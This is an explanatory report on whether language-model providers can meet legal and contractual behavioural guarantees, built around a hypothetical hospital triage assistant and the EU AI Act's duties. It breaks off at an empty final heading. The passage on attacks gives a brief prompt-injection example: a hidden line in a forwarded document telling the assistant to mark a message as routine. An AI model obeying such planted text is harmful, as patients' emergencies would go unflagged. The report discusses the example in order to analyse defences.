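# Legal and contractual demands for guaranteed behaviour from language-model providers, and whether alignment methods can meet them

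## What a behavioural guarantee is and who is asked to give one

A behavioural guarantee is a commitment, required by law or included in a contract, that a system will or will not act in a stated way under stated conditions. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text in reply. Organisations now use them in medical triage, credit, hiring and public services, where an error can seriously affect a person's health, safety, rights or livelihood. Legislators, regulators and customers have begun to ask the firms that supply language models to take responsibility for how the models behave.

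A hypothetical hospital receives 200,000 written messages a year from patients, 4,000 of which describe emergencies. It wants to buy a language-model assistant that answers the routine messages and passes every emergency to a nurse. The hospital will accept at most 1 missed emergency in 1,000, or four a year.

Measurements on real patient messages give a sense of how demanding this is. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, ran several tools on 2,000 messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Physicians had found a hazard in 165 of the messages. GPT-5.5, instructed to err towards escalation, caught 53 of the 165, and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 49. A much simpler statistical classifier caught 160, but only by flagging 1,825 of the 2,000 messages. Newer models have since appeared, and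 "hazard" covers more than the hospital's emergencies, so these figures do not predict how the hospital's assistant would perform. But a limit on misses means little without a limit on false alarms, because an assistant could meet it by forwarding all 200,000 messages to the nurse, which would save no work.

Anyone who receives such a demand, or has to judge whether a supplier has met it, needs to know exactly what the supplier owes and whether the available methods can deliver it.

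### What the promise can mean

Suppose the hospital's tender reads "the supplier guarantees that the assistant recognises emergencies". If that sentence creates an outcome duty, the supplier is in breach whenever the assistant misses an emergency, however careful the supplier was. If it creates a process duty, the supplier complies by taking certain steps, such as testing on real messages and keeping a register of risks, even if the assistant then misses a heart attack. A duty to disclose is less demanding still. The supplier must tell the hospital what the assistant can and cannot do, for example that nobody tested it on messages in Polish, and the hospital draws its own conclusions.

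Scholars of regulation have long drawn a similar distinction. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer contrast rules that direct firms to plan towards a public goal with the more traditional rules that prescribe a technology or a level of performance. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) favour management rules for AI because they consider fixed barriers unrealistic. An outcome standard also requires the regulator to state the desired outcome clearly, which The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies as a difficulty. The hospital can come close to doing this because it has one task in mind, but a legislature writing rules for every use of a language model cannot.

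Meeting process duties does not rule out risk. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, applies its strictest product requirements to systems in certain categories of use, and calls these systems high-risk. RTR's *Provider obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator, acknowledges that risks may persist in a system that meets all of those requirements. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* turns the Act's disclosure duties into a checklist for suppliers. One item on the 2026 checklist is whether the instructions for use identify the supplier of any third-party model inside the product.

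Demands also differ in strength. They can be absolute ("never misses an emergency"), numerical ("misses at most 1 in 1,000") or open ("misses as few as the state of the art allows"). An open demand asks for the best achievable result and leaves someone to decide later what that was. Laws often use open wording. For example, *Recital 74* of the EU AI Act refers to an "appropriate level" of accuracy. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the Act in terms of reasonableness and residual risk, which is the risk left after all protective measures. The strength of a demand is independent of the type of duty, so a contract can make a process duty absolute, for example by requiring the provider to test every new release.

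Absolute promises about language models face a mathematical limit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) studies guards, which are programs that inspect each output and either block it or let it pass. A guard can stop every forbidden output by blocking everything, but a guard without errors must also pass every permitted output. The paper proves that, for a model able to produce any text, such a guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide for every possible output whether it breaks the rule. No such algorithm exists for idealised rules about whether a text is true or what would happen if someone ran it as a program.

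Amer and colleagues set out the limits of the proof. The proof does not show how often a guard will err in practice, and it does not rule out exact enforcement where outputs are bounded or where a monitor can stop each action. They advise replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. The hospital's figure supplies the error rate but not the operating conditions: which patients, which languages, which version of the software, and whether anyone is trying to make the assistant fail.

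That last condition separates two different promises. Patients who write vaguely or play down their pain are ordinary users, and their messages can be hard enough to handle. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers 960 responses from OpenAI's consumer health tool to cases written by clinicians, none of which involved an attack on the tool. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the clear emergencies. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* that, in the same test, advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when relatives or friends in the case made light of the symptoms.

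An attacker searches for inputs that make the assistant fail. For example, they might hide a line in a forwarded document that instructs the assistant to mark the whole message as routine. A failure rate measured on ordinary messages describes how often failures occur by chance, so it sets no limit on what an attacker can find. The EU AI Act lists robustness and cybersecurity separately among its requirements for high-risk systems, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find that both call for resilience against disruptions of performance. A hospital that wants protection from both chance failures and attacks should ask for both, with separate evidence for each.

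### Who owes the duty and who controls the model

A system like the hospital's usually involves three parties: the provider of the general-purpose model, the provider of the system, and the deployer. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the EU AI Act as dividing roles in the same way. One organisation can hold more than one role, as a hospital would if it built its own assistant.

| Role | In the example | What it controls | What it often cannot see |
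|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A firm that trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it | Training data, alignment training, new versions | How patients write and what a missed message leads to |
| System provider | A health-software firm that sells the assistant under its own name | Instructions to the model, filters, the link to the nurse's queue | The model's training data and its known weaknesses |
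| Deployer | The hospital | Staffing, patient groups, when to switch the assistant off | The inner workings of both the model and the product |

The Act's definitions, which *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reproduces, depend on whose name a product carries and under whose authority someone uses it, not on who can alter the model. The health-software firm may therefore owe the hospital a result that depends on a model it can reach only over a network. The firm can rewrite its instructions to the model, add checks or send more messages to the nurse, but it usually cannot correct a fault in the model itself. Similarly, *Governance-as-Code* (2026) notes that the deploying organisation does not normally control the model's training data and relies largely on the developer's documentation.

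Making the developer solely responsible would not solve the problem, because the developer cannot foresee risks that arise only once a customer has connected the model to particular tools and a particular workplace. *Regulating AI Agents* makes this point about agents, systems that take actions as well as write text. Users also have incomplete knowledge. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), they understand best what they will do with a system but may know nothing of failures that people earlier in the supply chain have already found.

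*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) concludes that recording a firm as owner of the finished system should not by itself make that firm answerable for layers it cannot control. This is a sensible principle for allocating blame, but it does not help a firm that has already signed a contract accepting all the blame.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the software normally chooses at random, weighted by these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most probable token.

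Suppose the hospital's assistant must label each message "emergency" or "routine". For a message describing a textbook heart attack, the model might give "emergency" a probability of 99.9%. If the label is drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, it will still be wrong once in a thousand readings, which is the most the hospital allows. For "arm feels heavy since the new tablets", the probability might be 60%, so the same message would be labelled "routine" four times in ten.

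Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but some variation remains. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes randomness that designers intend from randomness introduced by the system that runs the model. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an example of the second kind. Engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

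The cause was rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result, and that order changed with the number of requests the server was handling together. When the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, their improved version took 42 seconds for work that the standard software finished in 26. Small numerical differences matter most where the model is undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that, with temperature above zero, these differences have a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, where a borderline message would fall.

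Cai and colleagues found such variation in finished answers when they tested six commercial systems on triage, giving each system 50 written urology cases three times through its ordinary web interface. Depending on the system, all three answers recommended the same level of care in 78% to 96% of cases. Four of the six advised hospital care for every emergency on every attempt, while one gave less urgent advice at least once for 3 of the 25 emergencies.

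Business customers usually want reproducible answers, according to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), and engineers can largely provide them. Reproducibility helps an investigator reconstruct an incident, but it doesn't make answers more accurate. A repeatable assistant that misreads a patient's message will misread it the same way every time. Reproducibility also applies only to identical messages, and the next patient will word the same complaint differently.

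### Alignment training and safeguard classifiers

After its initial training, a language model continues text in the style of its training data. Alignment training then makes it follow its developer's rules and its users' legitimate wishes. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the main methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its answers against written principles, and developers train it on the results.

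Both methods change probabilities across the whole model. Neither installs a rule such as "chest pain goes to the nurse" that the software must execute. The training examples cover a small sample of the conversations people might have, so behaviour in other conversations depends on how well the model generalises. A system provider can add written instructions, called a prompt, without any training, but the model may not follow them.

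A safeguard classifier is a separate model that inspects inputs or outputs and blocks or redirects those it flags as breaking a rule. In the hospital, a classifier could check each draft reply and send it to the nurse if it tells a patient with stroke symptoms to wait. The classifier typically produces a score, and its operator sets the threshold at which it intervenes. A low threshold catches more dangerous replies but also interrupts more harmless ones. Because the classifier learned from a finite set of labelled examples, it can miss a danger that the main model also missed.

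Ramnauth and colleagues conclude that existing approaches mostly provide "empirical risk reduction rather than enforceable behavioral guarantees". That conclusion nearly rules out an absolute promise, but a measured reduction in risk may be just the evidence needed to support a numerical one.

### Why a lift brake is easier to guarantee

European Union law imposes an absolute outcome duty for some products. Under *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014), a passenger lift must have a device against free fall that works independently of the ropes. The device must be able to stop the car, at its rated load and the highest speed the installer anticipates, without harming the occupants. The manufacturer can also follow a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard. The European Commission's *Lifts* explains that once the EU's Official Journal has cited such a standard, the law presumes that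 a product built to it meets the corresponding requirements.

This kind of duty is workable because load and speed describe most of the conditions the brake will operate in. Engineers can test a full car at top speed for stopping power and a nearly empty one for harsh deceleration, then use physics to predict what happens in between.

Messages to a hospital can be worded in practically unlimited ways, so they have no equivalent of a machine's rated load. A model that handles a dramatic message correctly will not necessarily handle a milder description of the same illness. Test writers also misjudge how people write: Basu and colleagues found colloquial language in 59.1% of real messages but in only 19.5% of those physicians had scripted for comparison.

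No one has a complete specification of the right answer either. Whether a message describes an emergency is a clinical judgement, and it takes more interpretation than whether a car stops. In the Medicaid study, three physicians labelled each message independently. They agreed well but not always, and the researchers settled the differences by majority vote or a senior physician's decision. If a contract is based on a count of missed emergencies, the parties therefore have to specify in it who decides what was an emergency. At 1 in 1,000, a few disputed labels could determine whether the supplier is in breach.

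The comparison with a lift's brake also fails because models are updated. A brake stays the same device until someone repairs or replaces it, and the lift's logbook records the work. A developer may change the model behind a service without changing the product's name or its place on the nurse's screen. Cai and colleagues caution that performance depends on the model version, task, prompt and language. If the hospital's supplier proves a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in March and the developer replaces the model in June, nobody knows the new rate until someone measures it.

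## Working out what the EU AI Act demands of a high-risk system

A hospital in the European Union that is looking for a legal duty would start with the EU AI Act. The Act's strictest product requirements apply only to high-risk systems, so the supplier has to classify the assistant before it can know its obligations. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces those requirements, Articles 8 to 15, from the official consolidated text in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database (document 02024R1689-20260727). That version includes the July 2026 amendments and is the one to quote in a tender.

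### Whether the use is high-risk

Article 6 defines two kinds of high-risk system. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that an outside body must assess under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. These include the laws on medical devices, toys and lifts. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, scoring the creditworthiness of individuals or deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

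The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply both routes. The Commission published them for consultation on 19 May 2026, and the final wording may differ. According to the draft, Annex III is an exhaustive list, and whether a system is on it depends on the purpose the provider defines for that system.

Point 5(d) is the entry that matters to the hospital. It covers systems that classify emergency calls, systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priority, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The assistant probably falls outside the part on emergency calls. The draft follows EU telecoms law, which treats an emergency call as contact with an officially recognised answering point to get immediate help. Text messages can count, but a hospital's general inbox is not such an answering point.

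The part on triage fits better. The draft's examples include software that prioritises patients in an emergency department and a chatbot that assesses the urgency of contacts with a mental health crisis service. The entry does not cover software that only schedules appointments. *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, also concludes that a crisis chatbot could be in scope.

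The draft includes the crisis chatbot because it performs a first triage and may misclassify someone. Both reasons apply to the assistant, which the hospital is buying to pick out emergencies and put them in front of a nurse. The supplier could object, with some force, that only 2% of the hospital's messages describe emergencies, whereas everyone who writes to a crisis service has already asked for urgent help. The draft's wording is also unclear. One paragraph lists systems that "dispatch" triage systems, which makes little sense, while another classifies triage systems outside medical-device law as high-risk without qualification. A cautious supplier would plan on the assistant being high-risk.

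The nurse's involvement does not take the system out of the high-risk category. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment, as long as they do not profile people. The European Commission warns in the draft that a provider cannot obtain this exemption simply by adding a human to the process. It treats software that alerts a call-taker to life-threatening calls in a queue as high-risk, even though the call-taker makes the decision. The hospital's assistant has a larger role, because it answers the messages it classifies as routine without a nurse seeing them. The supplier also could not avoid the category by selling the sorting and answering functions as separate modules, because the Commission would assess components with a joint purpose as one system.

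A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, simplified registration but kept both duties.

The assistant may instead be high-risk under Article 6(1), through medical-device law. The draft limits its examples of triage chatbots under point 5(d) to systems that carry out no clinical assessment or diagnosis. An assistant that reads "tight chest since breakfast" and infers how urgent the case is arguably does assess the patient, so it may meet the definition of a medical device in the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. If it does, and if that regulation requires an outside assessment, Article 6(1) applies. Otherwise, under the draft, point 5(d) applies.

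The assistant is therefore likely to be high-risk either way, but the route affects who assesses it, when the requirements start to apply, and possibly what they contain. The EU's amending regulation allows particular requirements in Articles 9 to 15 to be limited for Annex I products where the product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

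### What a high-risk system must achieve

The Act expresses its demands on performance in a handful of phrases, and they create different kinds of duty.

| Provision | Operative words | What the supplier must do | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8(1) | "generally acknowledged state of the art" | Apply every requirement in light of the intended purpose and what the field can currently do | None of its own; a yardstick for the other duties |
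| Article 9(5) | residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" | Reduce risks by design, then by controls, then by information and training, until the rest is acceptable | Process duty, with a limit on the risk that may remain |
| Article 9(8) | "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" | Choose measures and limits in advance, then test against them before release | Process duty |
| Article 15(1) | "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Build a system that reaches this level and performs consistently throughout its lifecycle | Outcome duty with an open standard |
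| Article 15(3) | accuracy levels and metrics "shall be declared" | Put them in the instructions for use | Process duty, in the form of disclosure |
| Article 15(4) | "as resilient as possible" | Make the system withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies, and take technical and organisational measures to that end | Outcome duty with an open standard, plus a process duty |
| Article 15(5) | "resilient" | Make the system withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance | Outcome duty with an open standard |

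The outcome duties in Article 15 concern how well the system performs overall, so one missed heart attack does not prove a breach. But a supplier whose assistant misses far too many emergencies cannot defend itself by showing that it kept a good risk register.

None of these provisions contains a number. Article 9(8) leaves the provider to choose the probabilistic threshold, which is a limit on how often a stated failure may occur, such as 1 missed emergency in 1,000. The threshold must be appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and the provider must set it before testing, which prevents the provider from changing the limit after a disappointing result. Article 15(3) then requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy to its customers.

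The choice of metric can matter more than the choice of limit. An assistant that labelled all 200,000 of the hospital's messages as routine would be right 196,000 times. Its supplier could truthfully declare 98% accuracy, although the assistant would miss every emergency. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act treats accuracy as an objective that providers can measure in various ways, and lets them choose the metric. The appropriate metrics for the hospital are the share of emergencies the assistant misses and the share of routine messages it forwards unnecessarily.

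Article 13 gives the hospital some help by requiring the instructions for use to state the accuracy the deployer can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the performance for particular groups of people. If the assistant does worse on messages in Polish or messages about children, the hospital should find that in the instructions. Article 10 requires test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and setting the provider intends the system for. Scripted cases alone would be weak evidence, since Basu and colleagues found that real messages were far more colloquial.

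Article 8(1) restricts the limit a supplier can choose, because it makes the state of the art part of the test. If comparable assistants miss 1 emergency in 200, a supplier will struggle to defend a limit of 1 in 20. The same rule can work against the hospital. If no available system misses as few as 1 in 1,000, the Act is unlikely to require that figure, and the hospital has to get that promise by contract or do without it.

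If even the best available assistant is dangerous, the law may not allow anyone to sell the product for this purpose yet. Article 9(5) requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and keeping up with the state of the art does not by itself meet that requirement. The supplier can argue that Article 9(3) confines the risk-management duties to risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce. But that exception is narrower than it looks, because information alone can reduce many risks. For instance, the supplier could tell the hospital not to use the assistant for messages from patients who have just had surgery.

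Article 9(5) also does not specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable. In practice the provider has to judge first, and an authority may later disagree. The authority can check whether the provider followed the order of measures. A warning in the manual is not enough if the supplier could have reduced missed emergencies by lowering the score at which the assistant forwards a message.

Nolte and colleagues note that the Act also does not define "consistent" performance or explain how to measure it. They suggest low variance in accuracy or robustness over time as a possible measure, but some variation is unavoidable and the tolerable amount depends on the use. For the assistant, the duty covers changes between model versions as well as differences between repeated answers to the same message. If the assistant falls well below its declared level after a change of model, the supplier has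 a problem under Article 15(1), even if each version always gives the same answer to the same message.

The requirements apply to the whole system, of which the language model is only one component. Nolte and colleagues interpret Article 15 as requiring an assessment of each component, followed by a combined assessment of the system. The health-software firm would therefore have to examine the model, the instructions it gives the model, any safeguard classifier and the link to the nurse's queue. If that link drops one message in 500, an emergency may not reach the nurse even when the model has recognised it.

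### Whether errors carry a stricter duty than attacks

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors but only "resilient" against attacks, and Nolte and colleagues argue that the duty on errors is stricter. They interpret the "appropriate level" in Article 15(1) as a general principle that Article 15(4) makes more specific, so for errors the appropriate level would be the highest possible. They suggest that the duties differ because errors and faults arise mainly from things within the provider's control, whereas attackers adapt to new defences and nobody can anticipate every attack.

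The same words also permit the opposite reading, because "as resilient as possible" allows for unavoidable failures, while "resilient" on its own has no such qualification. But an absolute duty to withstand every attack is implausible, because Article 15(5) goes on to require security measures that are appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

Articles 8 and 9 narrow the gap from both sides. As Nolte and colleagues acknowledge, Article 8(1) ties both duties to the intended purpose and the state of the art, Article 9(4) calls for a balance between the requirements, and Article 9(5) accepts some residual risk. So "as possible" cannot mean "whatever the drawbacks". Suppose a second classifier would halve the number of missed emergencies but send the nurse five times as many routine messages. If the extra messages would delay her reading of the real emergencies, the supplier could reasonably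 leave the classifier out, provided it records the comparison.

Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce the risks it has identified, through design, as far as technically feasible. It makes no exception for risks that attackers create. For example, a patient using the assistant exactly as the provider intended may forward a document containing a hidden instruction. A competent provider would foresee this, so the duty covers such attacks too.

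The remaining difference is one of degree, and Nolte and colleagues themselves call the standard for attacks only "(slightly) lower". The difference is mainly in what the supplier has to justify. It should be able to explain why it did not adopt a feasible improvement against errors, and why its defences against attacks suit the risk.

The 2026 amendment adds a more practical difference between the duties on cybersecurity and errors. Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The EU created no equivalent shortcut for errors. No court has yet had to choose between the readings, because neither duty applies before December 2027.

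### Human oversight as part of the design

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A provider that relies on a human reviewer to make up for an unreliable model must therefore design the system to support that reviewer. The provider must build in oversight measures or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. These must enable the people in charge to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

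The hospital's plan has a gap here, because a nurse who receives only the messages that the assistant forwards can correct false alarms but never sees a missed emergency. To make oversight effective, the supplier could let nurses browse the messages the assistant has answered as routine, reopen any of them, and switch the assistant off so that every message goes to the staff.

It could also send a random sample of routine messages to a nurse. A 5% sample would give a good estimate of the failure rate, but it would mean reading nearly 10,000 extra messages a year and would catch only about 1 in 20 missed emergencies. Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee effectively, but it does not guarantee that they will catch a given error. It applies in addition to the accuracy requirements, since one aim of oversight is to deal with risks that remain after the supplier has met the other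 requirements.

### How the supplier shows compliance

Before release, the supplier must prepare technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, and then keep it up to date. The documentation supports a conformity assessment, the formal check of compliance under Article 43. Who carries out this check depends on why the system is classed as high-risk.

If the assistant is high-risk only because of point 5(d), the supplier assesses its compliance itself. According to the European Union's amending regulation, biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves notified bodies, the independent organisations that governments authorise to assess products. A supplier of triage software can therefore declare its own product compliant without an outsider repeating its tests. The hospital should ask for the test report as well as the declaration.

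If the assistant is a medical device that needs outside assessment, the supplier follows the procedure in medical-device law, and the notified body examines the AI Act's requirements as part of it. The same procedure applies if the product also matches a use in Annex III, so the supplier needs only one assessment. Notified bodies already authorised under the product laws may assess AI systems on certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

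Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. For a product containing high-risk AI, the amended Article 43 allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's requirements for such systems. While those standards or specifications are incomplete, the manufacturer still needs an outside assessment.

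Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine for most breaches by a system provider as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for supplying misleading information as €7.5 million or 1%. Patients can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules on products already on sale.

An authority can see from the file whether the supplier set its thresholds before testing and whether the instructions declare an accuracy level. It would probably find it much harder to prove that a declared level was not "appropriate", because it would have to establish what comparable systems achieve and how much risk is acceptable in triage. The vagueness of that term also leaves the supplier unsure of its duty.

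### Where the harmonised standards stand

Harmonised standards are supposed to reduce this uncertainty. As the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, it asks the recognised European standards bodies for a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, adopts a decision to cite it in the Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, systems that meet it are presumed to comply with the law. In its request for standards under the AI Act, the Commission limits this presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the cited standard covers.

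The first standard for the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. It sets requirements for the management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that wrote the standard, announced its publication at the end of July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) said the standard was expected to be cited in the Official Journal later that year.

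Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists the citation as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and says the standard applies as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026. That date fits the expected timetable. But the tracker is a secondary source, so before relying on the presumption of conformity, a supplier should read the decision itself to check which of the supplier's duties the citation covers.

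Even if its citation is confirmed, EN 18286 would provide little evidence that an assistant meets the hospital's figure. The standard helps a supplier show that it has sound procedures for managing its AI systems, but a supplier could follow all of them and still sell an assistant that misses 1 emergency in 10.

Standards on risk management, accuracy and robustness, and cybersecurity would be more useful, because they would address Articles 9 and 15 directly. Nolte and colleagues give 30 April 2025 as the Commission's original deadline for the standards. The first to be published, EN 18286, appeared more than a year after that date. The others are still drafts, so they give no presumption of compliance and their content can change.

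A standard can set performance levels as well as terms and test methods, so a future one could contain a pass mark, though Article 15 doesn't require it. Article 15(2) directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues want the standards to explain how providers should choose an accuracy measure and how much variation still counts as consistent. A general standard covering triage, recruitment and credit scoring could hardly set one acceptable failure rate for all three. Suppliers would do better to expect instructions on how to measure, and to prepare to justify their own limit.

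### When the requirements apply

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because the standards and the national authorities were not ready, the European Union postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The earlier date applies to the hospital's assistant if it is high-risk only under point 5(d), but the supplier has eight more months if it is high-risk as a medical device.

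Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that these dates are fixed and do not depend on the publication of standards. A supplier may therefore have to justify its system's level of accuracy in December 2027 without a harmonised accuracy standard to follow. Patients must already be told that they are interacting with an AI system, a smaller duty that has applied to the assistant since 2 August 2026.

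Under a grace period for systems already on the market, a supplier that lawfully sells the first copy of its assistant before the relevant date can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Replacing the language model inside the assistant may well count as a significant change. An assistant launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt while a competitor launched a month later has to comply in full. As Legal 500 notes, systems intended for public authorities are subject to a separate rule, so a public hospital cannot assume that its supplier's exemption will last.

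## Working out what the developer of the underlying model owes

The health-software firm that sells the hospital its assistant normally has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, even though another company trained the underlying model. The firm therefore needs to know what that company owes it.

In the EU, a model's developer must supply information about it and, if the model is among the most advanced, keep the risk of large-scale harm acceptable. Three US states have passed laws that require the largest developers to follow their own safety rules. None of these laws requires a developer to make its model recognise a given share of emergencies, so a supplier that wants the developer to promise this has to negotiate it.

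### Information about the model

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out what the AI Act requires of every developer of a general-purpose model. The developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It must also give information to firms that plan to build the model into their own systems.

That information must give the firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. This wording is broad enough that a supplier that has to declare its assistant's accuracy could argue that it needs the developer's test results on medical text, or on Polish. The developer could reply that it may protect its trade secrets and that it has never tested the supplier's product. Either way, Article 53 only requires disclosure here, so a developer that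 truthfully reports that its model often overlooks emergencies has met this duty.

Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers that sign its transparency chapter must send their documentation to system providers within 14 days, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay. The standard form includes intended uses, training methods and the software a customer needs to run the model. The categories the institute lists don't include failure rates for particular tasks, so the supplier should ask the developer specific questions, including which languages it tested and which failures it knows about.

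Article 53 doesn't require developers of free and open-source models to provide this documentation if the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are public and the model doesn't pose systemic risk. A supplier that builds on such a model can examine and alter it, but may have nobody to ask about it.

The supplier might also fine-tune the model by training it further on its own examples, such as old patient messages. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that fine-tuning does not automatically make a firm the provider of a general-purpose model. The supplier would not normally take over the developer's duties, but it could no longer assume that the developer's test results apply to the altered model.

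These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Extra duties for the most advanced models

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists risk assessment, risk mitigation and incident reporting among these duties. The safety chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns them into detailed commitments. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

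A signatory starts by writing a framework for managing systemic risks. For each risk it normally defines tiers of measurable capability, such as how much help a model can give someone trying to make a biological weapon. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The signatory then explains which risks it will accept and why, and adds a safety margin in case tests understate the model's abilities or attackers get round the safeguards.

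The developer may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable by these criteria. Otherwise it must take appropriate measures, such as restricting access or adding safeguards, and assess the risks again. The developer therefore chooses its own limit under the Code, much as the system provider chooses a threshold under Article 9(8), but the developer has to justify that limit to the authorities.

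The Code's examples of suitable safeguards include filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees concerning the model's behaviour". The last of these comes close to what the hospital wants, but a signatory may choose other safeguards and offer no such guarantee.

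Before release, the signatory sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In it, the signatory must explain why the risks are acceptable and what could invalidate that judgement. The signatory must also include the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and describe the limitations of the safeguards. Finally, the report must cover how the developer intends the model to behave, including which instructions take priority and which topics it should refuse.

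A missed heart attack is not a systemic risk, and the safety chapter applies to models, not to the systems that customers build with them, so a signatory could keep every commitment while selling a model that reads patients' messages badly. Parts of the report would still help the supplier. For example, if the developer trained the model to refuse questions about lethal doses, the supplier would want to test what happens when a patient writes that she has taken too many tablets. The Code gives the supplier no right to see the full report, but the supplier can ask for the relevant parts. The Code recognises that cooperation with system providers may involve agreements to share information.

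### The supplier's right to cooperation

The most useful provision on what the supplier owes is Article 25(4), which the European Commission's *Article 25* reproduces as amended in July 2026. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

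For the hospital's assistant, that could include notice before the developer replaces the model, time to test the new version and a list of known failures. The Act does not prescribe these terms. The AI Office may publish template terms for such contracts, but using them would be voluntary. A developer can give all the help it promised and still supply a model that misses too many emergencies.

Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source components but not general-purpose models. It is hard to see how its requirements would work for a model that a supplier downloads from a public website, since the developer may not know the supplier exists.

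CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that supply chains are often more complicated than the Act's roles suggest. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes firms that fine-tune a model from those that integrate it into a product. The health-software firm might use a model that one company trained and another fine-tuned, along with a safeguard classifier from a third. It would then need to work out which company can provide each piece of evidence.

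Article 25 is one of the postponed rules on high-risk systems and will apply in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the supplier has to rely on Article 53 and its contract.

### Whether terms of use keep the developer out

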